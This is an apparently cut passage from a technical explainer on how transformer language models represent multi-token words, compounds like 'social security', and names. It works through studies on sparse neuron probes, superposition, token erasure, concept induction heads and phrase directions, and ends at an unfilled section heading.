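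On English Wikipedia text, they could add about 10,100 of the 14,100 words they tried. This shortened the text by 10.5% and barely changed the model's accuracy at predicting the next token, which went from 52.2% to 51.9%. When they instead used the average of the pieces' embeddings for each new entry, accuracy fell to 47.3%. On Arabic text, only about 700 of 4,400 words passed the initial test. The saved vectors again preserved accuracy (53.2% against 53.5% before), while the averages reduced it to 21.1%. The vector at the last token therefore contains useful information that the average of the pieces' embeddings does not.

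The practical motive is strongest for languages that tokenizers split into too many tokens. Mehta and colleagues calculate that Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, which makes models slower and more expensive to use. They tested the method on fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and trained the embeddings further after adding the new words. Saved vectors beat averages and other simple starting points for most languages in non-Latin scripts, with gains of around 20 points for several languages. Averages worked best for languages in the Latin script. The method also did poorly for languages that the model doesn't officially support, presumably because its internal vectors for their words are already weak.

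A rebuilt word works better than the average of its parts in some cases, but not all. Mehta and colleagues extended the method to fragments such as "Lay", which let them add two to three times as many vocabulary entries from a small sample of text and made the encoding of Burmese up to three times as efficient. *Vocab Diet*, also from 2026, frees existing vocabulary slots instead of adding entries. It uses vector arithmetic, with small trained modules added to a frozen model, to free 10 to 40% of the slots with little loss of performance. A sum of parts is apparently good enough for many words.

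*Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to phrases. It trains a single embedding to replace a frequent sequence of tokens, and gives "machine learning" as an example. The embedding has to lead to the same predictions as the separate words, but it doesn't have to match the vectors the model would compute for them. Such an embedding can show that one vector is enough to replace a phrase. It can't show that the model forms one when it reads the words, because the vector comes from separate training.

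## Does a compound such as "social security" have a neuron of its own?

The experiments on split words measured whole vectors at a word's last token and hardly examined the neurons inside the MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues made the first direct search for neurons that detect compounds, using seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found many neurons that distinguish a compound from phrases sharing one of its words, but these neurons also fire on a great many unrelated phrases. A compound therefore seems to have a small group of neurons, each shared with many other phrases, rather than one of its own.

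### How a sparse probe picks out neurons

An ordinary linear probe gives every neuron in a layer a weight, adds up the weighted activations and gives a positive result if the total passes a threshold. With thousands of weights, it can succeed by combining weak signals from across the layer, so its success reveals little about any particular neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited the probe to k neurons and set all other weights to zero. A probe with k = 1 tests whether one neuron is enough, and raising k shows how much additional neurons help.

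Choosing the neurons is the hard part. Each layer of the smallest Pythia has 2,048 of them, which makes about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The simplest shortcut takes each neuron's average activation on positive examples, subtracts its average on negative ones, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. Researchers can also train a probe on many neurons and repeatedly discard those with the smallest weights or, for small k, use an algorithm that searches for the provably best set. Gurnee and colleagues then scored each probe on text it had not seen in training:

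precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that the probe detects. F1 is high only if both are high.

The choice of method mattered little. Averaged over models and features, from parts of speech to programming languages, the simple shortcut reached an F1 of 0.832 with one neuron, and the search for the best set reached 0.831. Neurons picked at random scored 0.573 with one neuron and 0.755 with eight. Random neurons evidently carry much information about most features, so only a very high score distinguishes a neuron from the others.

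### Twenty-one compounds

To find compounds, Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in a held-out part of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They dropped pairs in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. From the rest, they chose by hand 21 pairs whose meaning they judged to be quite distinct from that of the separate words. The list includes "social security", "prime factors", "credit card", "living room" and "side effects", but also "federal government", whose meaning seems fairly easy to work out from its words.

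The dataset for each compound had 2,000 snippets of 24 tokens that end in the compound. It also had 4,000 that end in the compound's first word followed by something else, such as "social media", and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by something else, such as "national security". The probe received only the activations at the last token.

These negatives make the test much harder than one against random text, because a neuron has to respond to the combination of the two words to score close to 1. A neuron that detects only "security" would fire on all 2,000 positive snippets and on 4,000 of the negative ones. Its recall would be 1 and its precision one third, for an F1 of 0.5. A neuron that detects only that the previous token was "social" would do equally badly.

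For each compound, many single neurons separated the two classes almost perfectly. Such neurons can appear only from Layer 1 onward, because Pythia models run the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so the MLP in Layer 0 receives no information about earlier tokens.

### The same neurons on ordinary text

When Gurnee and colleagues recorded these neurons over a much wider range of text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Without this wider test, the neurons would have appeared to be dedicated to compounds.

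Their main example is neuron 111 in Layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. It fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have missed its response to "prime factors".

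A neuron can have nearly perfect precision on the test but low precision in ordinary text, because precision depends on the negatives. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron fires on every "social security" and on one in a thousand other tokens. Among 8,000 negative snippets it would give about 8 false alarms, and its precision would be above 99%. If the compound ends at one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, then in ten million tokens the neuron would fire on 100 real cases and about 10,000 others, for a precision of about 1%.

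All the compound neurons had higher recall than precision, even on the test snippets. They seldom missed the compound and more often fired where it was absent. This pattern is consistent with each neuron responding to several phrases, but a neuron for a broader category that includes the compound would also show it.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a study with a similar result. Voita and colleagues found that most early-layer neurons specialised in sets of short word sequences, and the majority fired on many of them.

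### Adding up three neurons

If every neuron that detects "social security" also fires on other text, later layers need some way to distinguish the phrase from that text. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the combined activations of several neurons make this possible. They picked three neurons from one layer that each fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire on phrases with only one of the words. Each also fired on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

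To see why the sum works, suppose three neurons each output 1 for "social security" and 1.5 for some other phrase, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 3 for "social security" but only 1.5 for each of those other phrases.

| Phrase that ends at this token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
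| living room | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| credit card | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| national security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No threshold on neuron A alone can isolate "social security", because any threshold low enough to include it also includes "prime factors". A threshold of 2 on the sum of the three neurons' activations does isolate it. The scheme fails if another phrase activates two of the three neurons at 1.5 each, since its sum is then also 3. It therefore depends on how little the groups of neurons for different phrases overlap. Each neuron can belong to many groups, provided that the other neurons in the group are different each time.

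This would give "social security" its own direction in the layer's activation space, but not its own neuron. If the three neurons' output weights have a component in common, their contributions to the residual stream add up along it, and a later layer can easily use the sum. But the researchers chose these neurons and added up their activations themselves, so the model doesn't necessarily use this sum.

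### Why word sequences are easy to share neurons between

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion two-token sequences. The smallest Pythia has 12,288 neurons across all its layers, so there are more than 200,000 possible sequences per neuron. Most of these sequences never occur in real text. But even if only one in 10,000 were worth recognising, that would leave 250,000 sequences, or about 20 per neuron, and the neurons have other functions too.

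Groups of neurons can represent many more phrases. If each phrase uses three neurons and any two phrases share at most one, a layer of 2,048 neurons could represent almost 700,000 phrases. Each neuron would then belong to about a thousand phrases. The real capacity must be lower, because a neuron in this model has only 512 input weights and can't respond to an arbitrary list of a thousand pairs. Still, sharing neurons could close most of the gap.

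Word sequences also cause unusually little interference when they share neurons. Two different two-token sequences, such as "social security" and "prime factors", can never end at the same token, whereas rare independent features do occasionally occur together. The model therefore doesn't have to handle two of these sequences being present at once. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it would otherwise have to treat a medium value and a high one as the same while separating both from a low one, which is difficult with the usual activation functions. Sequences of different lengths can still end at the same token, as "security number" and "social security number" do.

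A phrase is also either present or absent, so a neuron's activations with and without it are clearly separated. A model recognizes French text from many small clues, so the activation varies more gradually, and a small true value is easy to confuse with interference from another feature. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected features like French text to have a dedicated neuron more often than phrases.

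### Signs in the weights

If early neurons really do share phrases, their weights might show it. Gurnee and colleagues worked out what to look for with an idealised case, in which n mutually exclusive features share just two dimensions. Place their directions at equal distances around a circle of radius α. When one feature is present, the reading along its own direction is α², and the reading along each neighbour's direction is α² cos(2π/n). A neuron that recovers the feature needs a bias b, a constant added before the activation function, that brings the neighbours' readings down to zero and leaves its own reading at 1:

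α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

As more features share the space, the input weights have to be larger and the bias more negative. Going from 5 features to 100 raises α² from about 1.45 to about 507 and lowers b from about −0.45 to about −506.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the product of these two quantities for every neuron in all seven models. The early layers differed markedly from the others in the predicted direction, and the researchers concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use far more superposition than the rest.

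The inference is fairly loose, as they acknowledge. Their construction has one neuron for each feature, while the claim concerns layers with fewer neurons than features. Something else might also produce the same weights. A neuron dedicated to a single phrase would need a negative bias too, just as the "machine learning" detector described earlier subtracts 1.5 to ignore "machine" or "learning" alone. The weights suggest that early neurons respond selectively to combinations of inputs, but they can't show how many phrases each neuron helps detect.

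The researchers also tested whether neurons are the right units to study. In the early layers of the model with 1 billion parameters, they compared the 50 best neurons for a compound with the 50 best directions from random mixtures of all the neurons. The neurons did better, which would not happen if they were no more meaningful than other directions. Usually one to five neurons scored notably higher than the rest, but many others still did well. When the probe could use more neurons, its error fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons and then stopped falling. The researchers suggest that this number may show how many neurons the model uses for a compound.

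### Compounds in small and large models

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Pythia models represent some features, such as programming languages and facts about people, with fewer neurons. To their surprise, how the models represented compounds hardly changed with size. The largest model has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many as the smallest, so it might be expected to give common phrases neurons of their own if phrases share neurons only because neurons are scarce. The researchers suggest that models learn features roughly in order of usefulness, and that common compounds are useful enough for even the smallest model to learn.

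This result doesn't show that large models share neurons between phrases as much as small ones do. The researchers measured sparsity by how well a probe performs with k neurons, and a neuron that fires on a thousand other phrases can already score close to 1 against the near misses in the test. The "social security" neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model could therefore fire on far fewer other phrases without visibly changing the curve. Finding out whether it does would require counting what else the neurons fire on at each model size.

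### Superposition or composition?

A probe that fails with one neuron and succeeds with three suggests superposition, but the label may instead combine several features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". They found separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender, and for particular sports. A probe with three such neurons could identify living female soccer players although the model has no single neuron for them.

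A probe can detect a compound even if the model represents only its separate words, because the probe can combine them itself. For example, if one neuron activates when the previous token is "social" and another when the current token is "security", a probe that reads both can detect the phrase by setting a threshold on the sum of their activations.

The experiment largely rules out this version. Single neurons could separate the compound from the near misses, and the three neurons for "social security" mostly did not respond to phrases with only one of the words. The three neurons probably don't each cover a separate use of the phrase, such as "social security number" or "social security benefits", because then only one of them should fire at a time. It is harder to rule out that the neurons respond to broader properties that few other phrases share. "International Coven" and the German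 word for beauty don't suggest any such property for neuron 111, but that is a human judgment about what counts as related.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suggest when a combination should have its own unit. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort if their vocabulary is very small. But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would serve better. The paper proves a version of this claim for sparse representations in general and reports supporting evidence from two models that turn whole texts into vectors.

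The argument fits "red car" well but "social security" less well. "Social" and "security" often occur apart, which favours a unit for each word. But a model that has to predict "benefits" after the phrase also needs either a separate feature for the phrase or a later step that combines the words.

Researchers may also count a neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank" as evidence of superposition when it only detects the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine models. The same word used in two senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two different words with the same meaning did. Among the neurons that standard measures flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word.

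This objection doesn't undermine Gurnee and colleagues' main examples, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" share no word, and the near misses in the test would reveal a neuron that detects only "security". But it would matter to anyone counting how many phrases a neuron responds to, because a neuron that fires on "social security", "homeland security" and "airport security" may be detecting the word "security" rather than three separate compounds.

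### A larger test with 1,500 phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, extended the experiment from 21 compounds to 1,500 two-word phrases drawn from web text. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a wide substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output while using only a few of its many units at a time. This comparison is close to repeating the compound experiment with a sparse autoencoder, which differs mainly in that it reconstructs its own input.

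On the usual measure, AUC, the best neuron for each phrase scored a mean of 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked at the text on which each chosen unit fired most strongly. The strongest activation was on the target phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features, but in close to 0% for neurons.

This confirms, on a much larger set of phrases, the central 2023 finding that a neuron can pass the probe test for a phrase and still be very far from dedicated to it. It doesn't confirm that groups of neurons represent the phrases. Under superposition, a shared neuron would often fire hardest on something other than the phrase, but the same would be true in a layer that doesn't represent the phrase at all, where the best-scoring neuron merely happens to separate the test examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves warn that sparse probes can be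 accurate for concepts that the units do not represent.

Most phrases get their own feature in the transcoder, but this doesn't show that the model itself has a unit for each of them. A transcoder trains on activations from millions of texts, and a feature for a frequent phrase can help it compress them even if the model has no such unit. In a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well the transcoder matches the way small changes in the MLP's input alter the MLP's output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that each copy a single neuron scored the same by themselves, while all the others together scored only about 0.05. Most of the features that reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start were also copies of neurons. These results left them uncertain how far the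 phrase features belong to the original model.

One of their results suggests that the shortage of neurons matters. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many blocks and runs only a few of them on each token. This gives it about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with about 10,000 in Gemma 3 4B. In 20.1% of cases, the neuron chosen for a phrase in this model fired most strongly on that phrase. Some phrases may therefore get something close to their own neuron when a model has enough neurons, although the two models also differ in other ways.

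### Switching the neurons off

None of these tests shows that a model uses its compound neurons. Researchers have to switch the neurons off to find out. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that respond to contexts such as French text, but report no such test for compounds.

The closest evidence comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same kinds of prediction. They then removed each group, and separately removed everything else in the same layers, to test whether the group was necessary and sufficient within those layers. Of the groups they then classified with the help of another language model, 42.3% dealt with common phrases, more than any other kind.

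One group of six neurons, spread over five layers, promotes "each" as the start of "each other". After "farmers often come together to help", the model predicts "each" with a probability of 81%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction becomes "their". The group promotes "each" only where "each other" fits. So small groups of neurons can be important for particular phrases, but these neurons help the model to produce a phrase, whereas Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recognise one the model has just read.

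The same study shows why removing one neuron at a time can mislead. Another six-neuron group promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". In the layers concerned, the researchers kept only this group and a few constantly active neurons, then measured how far the predictions moved from normal by KL divergence, where 0 means no change. The score was 0.06 with all six neurons and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when any one was removed, even the one with the strongest individual effect. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. Not every group has such backups, and in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the score from 0.05 to 7.37.

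*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that neurons for single words or word pieces often have near duplicates, mostly in the first two layers. If compound neurons do too, switching off one "social security" neuron could have no visible effect because its duplicates act as backups, even though the model relies on the group.

A proper test would therefore remove the whole group at once, at the word "security", and measure how much the probability of continuations such as "benefits" falls. If the compound is stored in superposition, the model's predictions for "social security" should get much worse because the compound loses all its neurons, while predictions for each unrelated phrase that activates one of them should get only slightly worse because its other neurons still work. If the neurons merely happened to pass the probe test, removing them should do no more damage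 than removing three others that fire equally often. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for compounds.

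## Are names and compounds treated as units in the way split words are?

Names resemble both compounds and split words. "Neil Young" consists of two ordinary written words, as "social security" does, but its tokens are as uninformative about the singer as the tokens of "n|ort|he|astern" are about a direction. Experiments since 2024 suggest that models process names much as they process split words. Compounds appear in these experiments mostly as isolated examples, without separate scores in the main results. Nearly all of this evidence concerns vectors and directions rather than neurons.

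### Tokens that become unreadable at the end of a name

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to test whether a model's vector at one token records the tokens around it, for example whether the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" records that the previous token was "Star". Each probe received the vector at one position and predicted one token from the whole vocabulary. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each of five targets: the current token, the next one, and the three before it.

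Feucht and colleagues then applied the probes to 5,063 factual prompts that Llama2-7B completes correctly, such as one about which continent Mount Passel is in. At most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens after the early layers, but their accuracy on both dropped sharply at the last token of the subject's name. The same drop occurred at the last tokens of names in Wikipedia articles and of 80,606 multi-token words. Llama-3-8B, a later Meta model, showed a similar pattern. They call this effect erasure.

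Erasure seems to depend on tokens being joined. When a name was a single token, the probes could identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time. In longer names, probe accuracy dropped much less at the first and middle tokens than at the last. These results also count against the explanation that the probes had seen too few names in training, because accuracy should then have dropped similarly at these tokens.

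The researchers infer from this that the model has an implicit vocabulary of units larger than its tokens. They expect it to include split words, names and idioms such as "break a leg", because the tokens don't reveal the meaning of these expressions and the model has to store it. Information about the individual tokens disappears at the same position and in the same early layers for split words and names, so a shared process is the simplest explanation. But two different processes could produce the same pattern, and the researchers did not run this comparison on idioms or compounds.

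"Erasure" is also a slightly misleading term, because a linear probe trained on ordinary text fails whether the information is gone or the model has moved it to a different direction. Kaplan and colleagues got the same model to write out most multi-token words from vectors in layers 5 to 7, which means that much of the spelling must survive in some form. The probes show that the vector no longer encodes its tokens in the usual way.

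### A score for finding units in text

The researchers turned the effect into a score, ψ, that can search ordinary text for units. Let δ(t, i) be the drop between layer 1 and layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q,

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every position t in the sequence and, for each position, the two preceding tokens (i = −1 and i = −2). A drop counts as positive if the preceding token is inside the sequence and negative if it lies before the start. The negative terms penalise fragments such as "g|ary" in "Cal|g|ary". If the vectors at "g" and "ary" both lose information about "Cal", the score of the whole name rises, but the score of "g|ary" falls because "Cal" lies outside it.

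The table works through the score for "social security", treated as two tokens, with made-up drops in probability.

| Position of the probe | Token to identify | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| security | security | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| security | social | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| security | the token before "social" | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| social | the token before "social" | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| social | two tokens before "social" | 0 | 0 |

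The contributions add up to 1.5, and dividing by 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 gives a score of 0.30.

Erasure within a sequence can contribute at most 2/5 (0.4) to the score for two tokens and 4/7 (about 0.57) for three. But "lower case", the top item on one of the published lists, has three tokens and a score of 0.74. Under the formula, this is possible only if the probes also got better at identifying the tokens before the phrase. A high score can therefore reflect clearer information about the preceding text as well as erasure within the phrase.

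### What the recovered vocabularies contain

To extract a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in a document. They selected sequences from the highest score down, skipping any that overlapped with one already selected, until the selection covered the document. The final vocabulary included every multi-token sequence that appeared more than once. They did this for 500 Wikipedia articles and separately for 500 documents from the Pile.

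| Result on Wikipedia | Llama2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences recovered | about 1,800 | about 900 |
| Share that are multi-token words or names | 44.9% | 5% |
| Share of the articles' multi-token words recovered | 1.6% | 0.1% |

For Llama2-7B, the 44.9% consists of 30.6% words and 14.3% names. This result is hard to judge without knowing what share a random segmentation would produce. Multi-token words are very common in this text (80,606 in roughly 256,000 tokens), partly because the researchers identified words by splitting at spaces, so a word with a comma attached presumably counted as a multi-token word too.

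The very low recall matters more for judging individual phrases. The method misses more than 98% of the multi-token words, which the probe results suggest are units, so a phrase's absence from the list is almost no evidence that the model doesn't treat it as a unit.

Llama-3-8B's list has far fewer words and more code and long phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". The researchers suggest that this is because its tokenizer has a vocabulary four times as large, so it splits fewer words that the model must then assemble. That may be part of the reason, but the list also contains odd pieces such as "age of the United Kingdom". The probes show clear erasure in this model, so the score may be worse at finding this model's units.

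A few compounds appear near the top of Llama2-7B's list from the Pile, including "lower case", "wild type" and "processing elements". Multi-token words and names make up 29.7% of the sequences on that list. This figure doesn't count compounds like these, so it probably understates how many of the sequences are meaningful. But fragments also rank highly, such as "liquid cry" (apparently cut from "liquid crystal") on the same list and "enn State" on the Wikipedia list. A few examples among so many sequences aren't enough to show whether compounds generally behave as units.

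A better test would be to run the probes at "security" in "social security" and in "national security", and to do the same for many other pairs. If the model treats only the first phrase as a unit, "social" should become unreadable much faster than "national". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* describes another probe that might help, which uses early-layer activations to predict whether a model has successfully assembled a split word. Its AUROC is 0.94 to 0.97, depending on how much context the model has. It is unclear whether this probe would work on compounds, because the words used to develop it all have an intact version to compare with.

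### Writing out a name from one vector

The erasure probes show what a simple classifier can't recover from the vector at a name's last token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of the name the model itself can recover from that vector. They fed it back into the model in place of an ordinary input embedding, along with one trained vector, the same for every name, that acts as an instruction to write the name out. They kept the model's own weights fixed.

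The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When the researchers replaced the names with random three-token sequences and trained a new instruction vector for them, Microsoft's Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them. Vectors from the middle layers worked best. The number of tokens mattered less than how often the name occurs in the Pile, so a common name with several tokens can be easier to recover than a rare name with fewer tokens.

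The gap between 65% and 9% probably overstates how differently the model stores names and random sequences. About 13% of the names were single tokens, which are easier to recover. A name is also much easier to guess from partial information than a random sequence. If the vector contains only "Clinton" and something about American presidents, the model can supply "Bill". Frequent phrases that aren't names, such as "at the end of", would have been a fairer comparison.

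A second version of the experiment is more convincing on this point. The model could see the original text, so it only had to find the name and copy it. Phi-2 succeeded for 93% of names. With random sequences, it only had to copy the marked token and the two before it, but it never got above 19%. The model seems to find the boundaries of a name easily but to have great trouble with an arbitrary span of three tokens.

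Morand and colleagues also conclude that the last token doesn't generally contain the whole name, contrary to what researchers often assume. A single vector can hold almost any name, since they could train one from scratch that made the model write the name out. They suggest that storing a rare name's spelling in one place is largely unnecessary when attention can retrieve it from the text.

When the model got a name wrong, it sometimes wrote a related one. From the vector for "Rangoon" it wrote "Yangon", the city's current name, from "Major" it wrote "John Major", and from "Roberto Mancini" it wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another figure from Italian football. These vectors evidently represent something about what the name refers to, even when they don't preserve its spelling.

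Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens made the spelling easier to recover, but it made a linear map less accurate at predicting a landmark's country. The map reached 74% accuracy when it used the last token alone. For names, the last token seems to be a better source of meaning than of spelling, which fits the erasure results.

### Copying a token or copying a meaning

If a model represents words and names as units, its other components should be able to move them as units. One way to test this is to look at attention heads that copy earlier text. Token induction heads, a well-known type, copy one token at a time. Suppose "w|ax|wing" appeared earlier in the text and the model has just read another "w". A token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and raises the probability that "ax" comes next.

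This can't be enough for translation, where the number of tokens often changes. For example, "p|ommes| de| terre" has to become "pot|atoes", as Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They propose that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. The title refers to a psychological theory that people can read a word either by sounding it out or by recognising it whole. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot", apparently because only the route through meaning still worked.

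To find such heads, the researchers built prompts in which a string of random tokens came before a name, then appeared again, followed by the name's first token. For "waxwing", which begins with the tokens "w" and "ax", the prompt ended in "w". In a corrupted version, they replaced the whole first half with other random tokens, so there was no name to copy. They then took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the intact prompt, inserted it into the corrupted prompt, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one step later. A head that copies single tokens should help predict only "w" at that point. If it also helps predict "ax", it may be carrying information about the whole word.

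Single heads have tiny effects. The best head in Llama2-7B raised the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points on average, about ten times as much as the next best. In all four models tested, the largest effects for random tokens were at most a third as large as those for names, so the heads don't seem to copy arbitrary lists. But effects this small need further evidence to be persuasive.

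Attention patterns provide some of the evidence. Heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the last token of the name they were about to copy, while token heads attended to the next token to be copied. In "window|p|ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head to "ane". The correlation between score and attention was 0.44 for concept heads and 0.63 for token heads in Llama2-7B, and was significant in all the models.

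The strongest evidence comes from removing groups of heads. The researchers gave the models lists of ten words and asked them to translate the words, give synonyms or antonyms, or copy the list exactly. To remove a group, they replaced each head's output with its average over unrelated text.

| Task in Llama2-7B | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | largely unaffected |
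| Copying nonsense tokens | largely unaffected | fails |
| Copying English words | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by token or by meaning. When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama2-7B and asked it to copy a long sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop in a different form that does the same thing.

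Removing the concept heads, which were selected using 1,024 names, damaged the translation of ordinary words. This would not happen if unrelated mechanisms handled names and words and just happened to leave similar traces, so it is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the erasure results are.

It is less clear how general the division is. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. Even in Llama2-7B, the separation was weaker for single-token words, where copying the token is nearly the same as copying the word.

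### Meanings that can move between languages

Concept heads seem to copy representations that are largely independent of language. In one experiment, one prompt translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and another translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When the researchers copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first run into the second, the model often answered with "child", but in Chinese. A different set of heads encodes the task the model is performing. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one switched the answer to English without changing the word's meaning.

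*Translation Heads* (2026) reports a similar separation in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the vector for equivalence between English and French decodes to tokens from Russian, Arabic, Thai and Chinese, among others. The vector for the output language decodes to French words such as "que" and "tout".

None of these copying tests measures compounds separately. "Pommes de terre" (literally "apples of the earth") is a compound, but it appears only as an illustration. The names came from a dataset of factual statements, and the translation and synonym lists consist of single words. A list of compounds such as "hot dog" and "living room" would be easy to add. If concept heads copy a compound's meaning from its last word, removing those heads should hurt the translation of compounds about as much as it hurts the translation of split words.

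### Doing arithmetic on meanings

Concept and token heads can also help separate the kinds of information mixed in one vector. Each head contains a matrix that determines what it takes from a position and writes into the residual stream. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed these matrices for the top 80 concept heads in Llama2-7B and applied the sum to the vector at a word's last token. They call the sum a concept lens, and they built a token lens in the same way from token heads.

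The test used word analogies. If relations between words correspond to consistent directions, Athens − Greece + China should be closest to Beijing. On analogies of this kind, the nearest word in the test list was correct 80% of the time with the concept lens and 47% with the unprocessed vectors. The token lens did better where spelling matters, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses worked for turning singular nouns into plurals, but only the token lens worked for verbs.

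Strictly speaking, the lenses don't isolate subspaces, because each matrix uses all 4,096 dimensions. But accuracy held up when the researchers reduced each matrix to its 256 strongest components, so the relevant information occupies a relatively small part of the space. This is more direct evidence about directions than the copying experiments provide, but the directions encode relations such as "capital of" rather than individual words.

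Some additional tasks included multi-word names, such as "Sequoia National Park" and "Kevin Durant". Many of these tasks failed, but the failures are weak evidence about whether the names have representations of their own. Subtracting vectors works badly for relations in which many items share one answer, as many athletes share a sport and many parks share a country. The tasks included no compounds.

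### Reading "black hole" from an activation

The closest result for compounds comes from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026). Earlier lenses translate an activation into single tokens, so they might find only "black" in a vector that represents "black hole". The researchers wanted to read out the whole phrase and then check whether the model uses it.

Their method, Concept Lens, takes the tokens that an existing lens ranks highly and has the model complete them into candidate phrases. To build a vector for each candidate, such as "black hole", the researchers give the model an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." They subtract the normal activations at selected positions in that sentence and average what is left. The result should represent whatever the model has retained from the instruction.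 They then compare this vector with the original activation and rank the phrase alongside ordinary tokens.

To check the vectors, researchers cut 500 single-token words in two, as in "air|port", and compared each resulting vector with the known directions for all 500 intact words. The right word ranked first in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases across five models. Using only the first piece, or the average of both, ranked it first in at most 66.8% of cases.

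The main test used 2,400 prompts that imply a multi-token concept without naming it. One is a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the model presumably has to represent "black hole" first. With the better of two underlying lenses, Concept Lens ranked the intended concept in its top ten in at least one middle layer for 54.5% of prompts. Most failures happened because the concept was never among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, the figure rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and the lens.

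They also tested whether the model uses these directions. While the model processed a prompt that requires one concept, they removed that concept's direction from the activation and added the direction of another. In 16% to 59% of trials, again depending on the model and the lens, the answer that fits the new concept entered the model's top ten predictions and the original answer dropped out. Random directions of the same size did this in less than 2% of trials.

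So a multi-token concept can have a direction that affects the model's answers. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for compound neurons, because no one has tested whether those neurons affect answers. But the main results combine names, phrases and other concepts, and the results for compounds alone might be better or worse than the average.

The method also can't show where the model combined the two words. The vector for "black hole" comes from positions after the phrase, which can attend to "black" and "hole" separately. A model that already represents the phrase as a unit at "hole" could produce this vector, but so could one that combines the words only later. In the main test, the model has to infer the concept from a description that doesn't contain the phrase, which is a different task from combining the tokens of "black hole" when they appear in the text.

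## Does it matter whether a compound's meaning follows from its parts?

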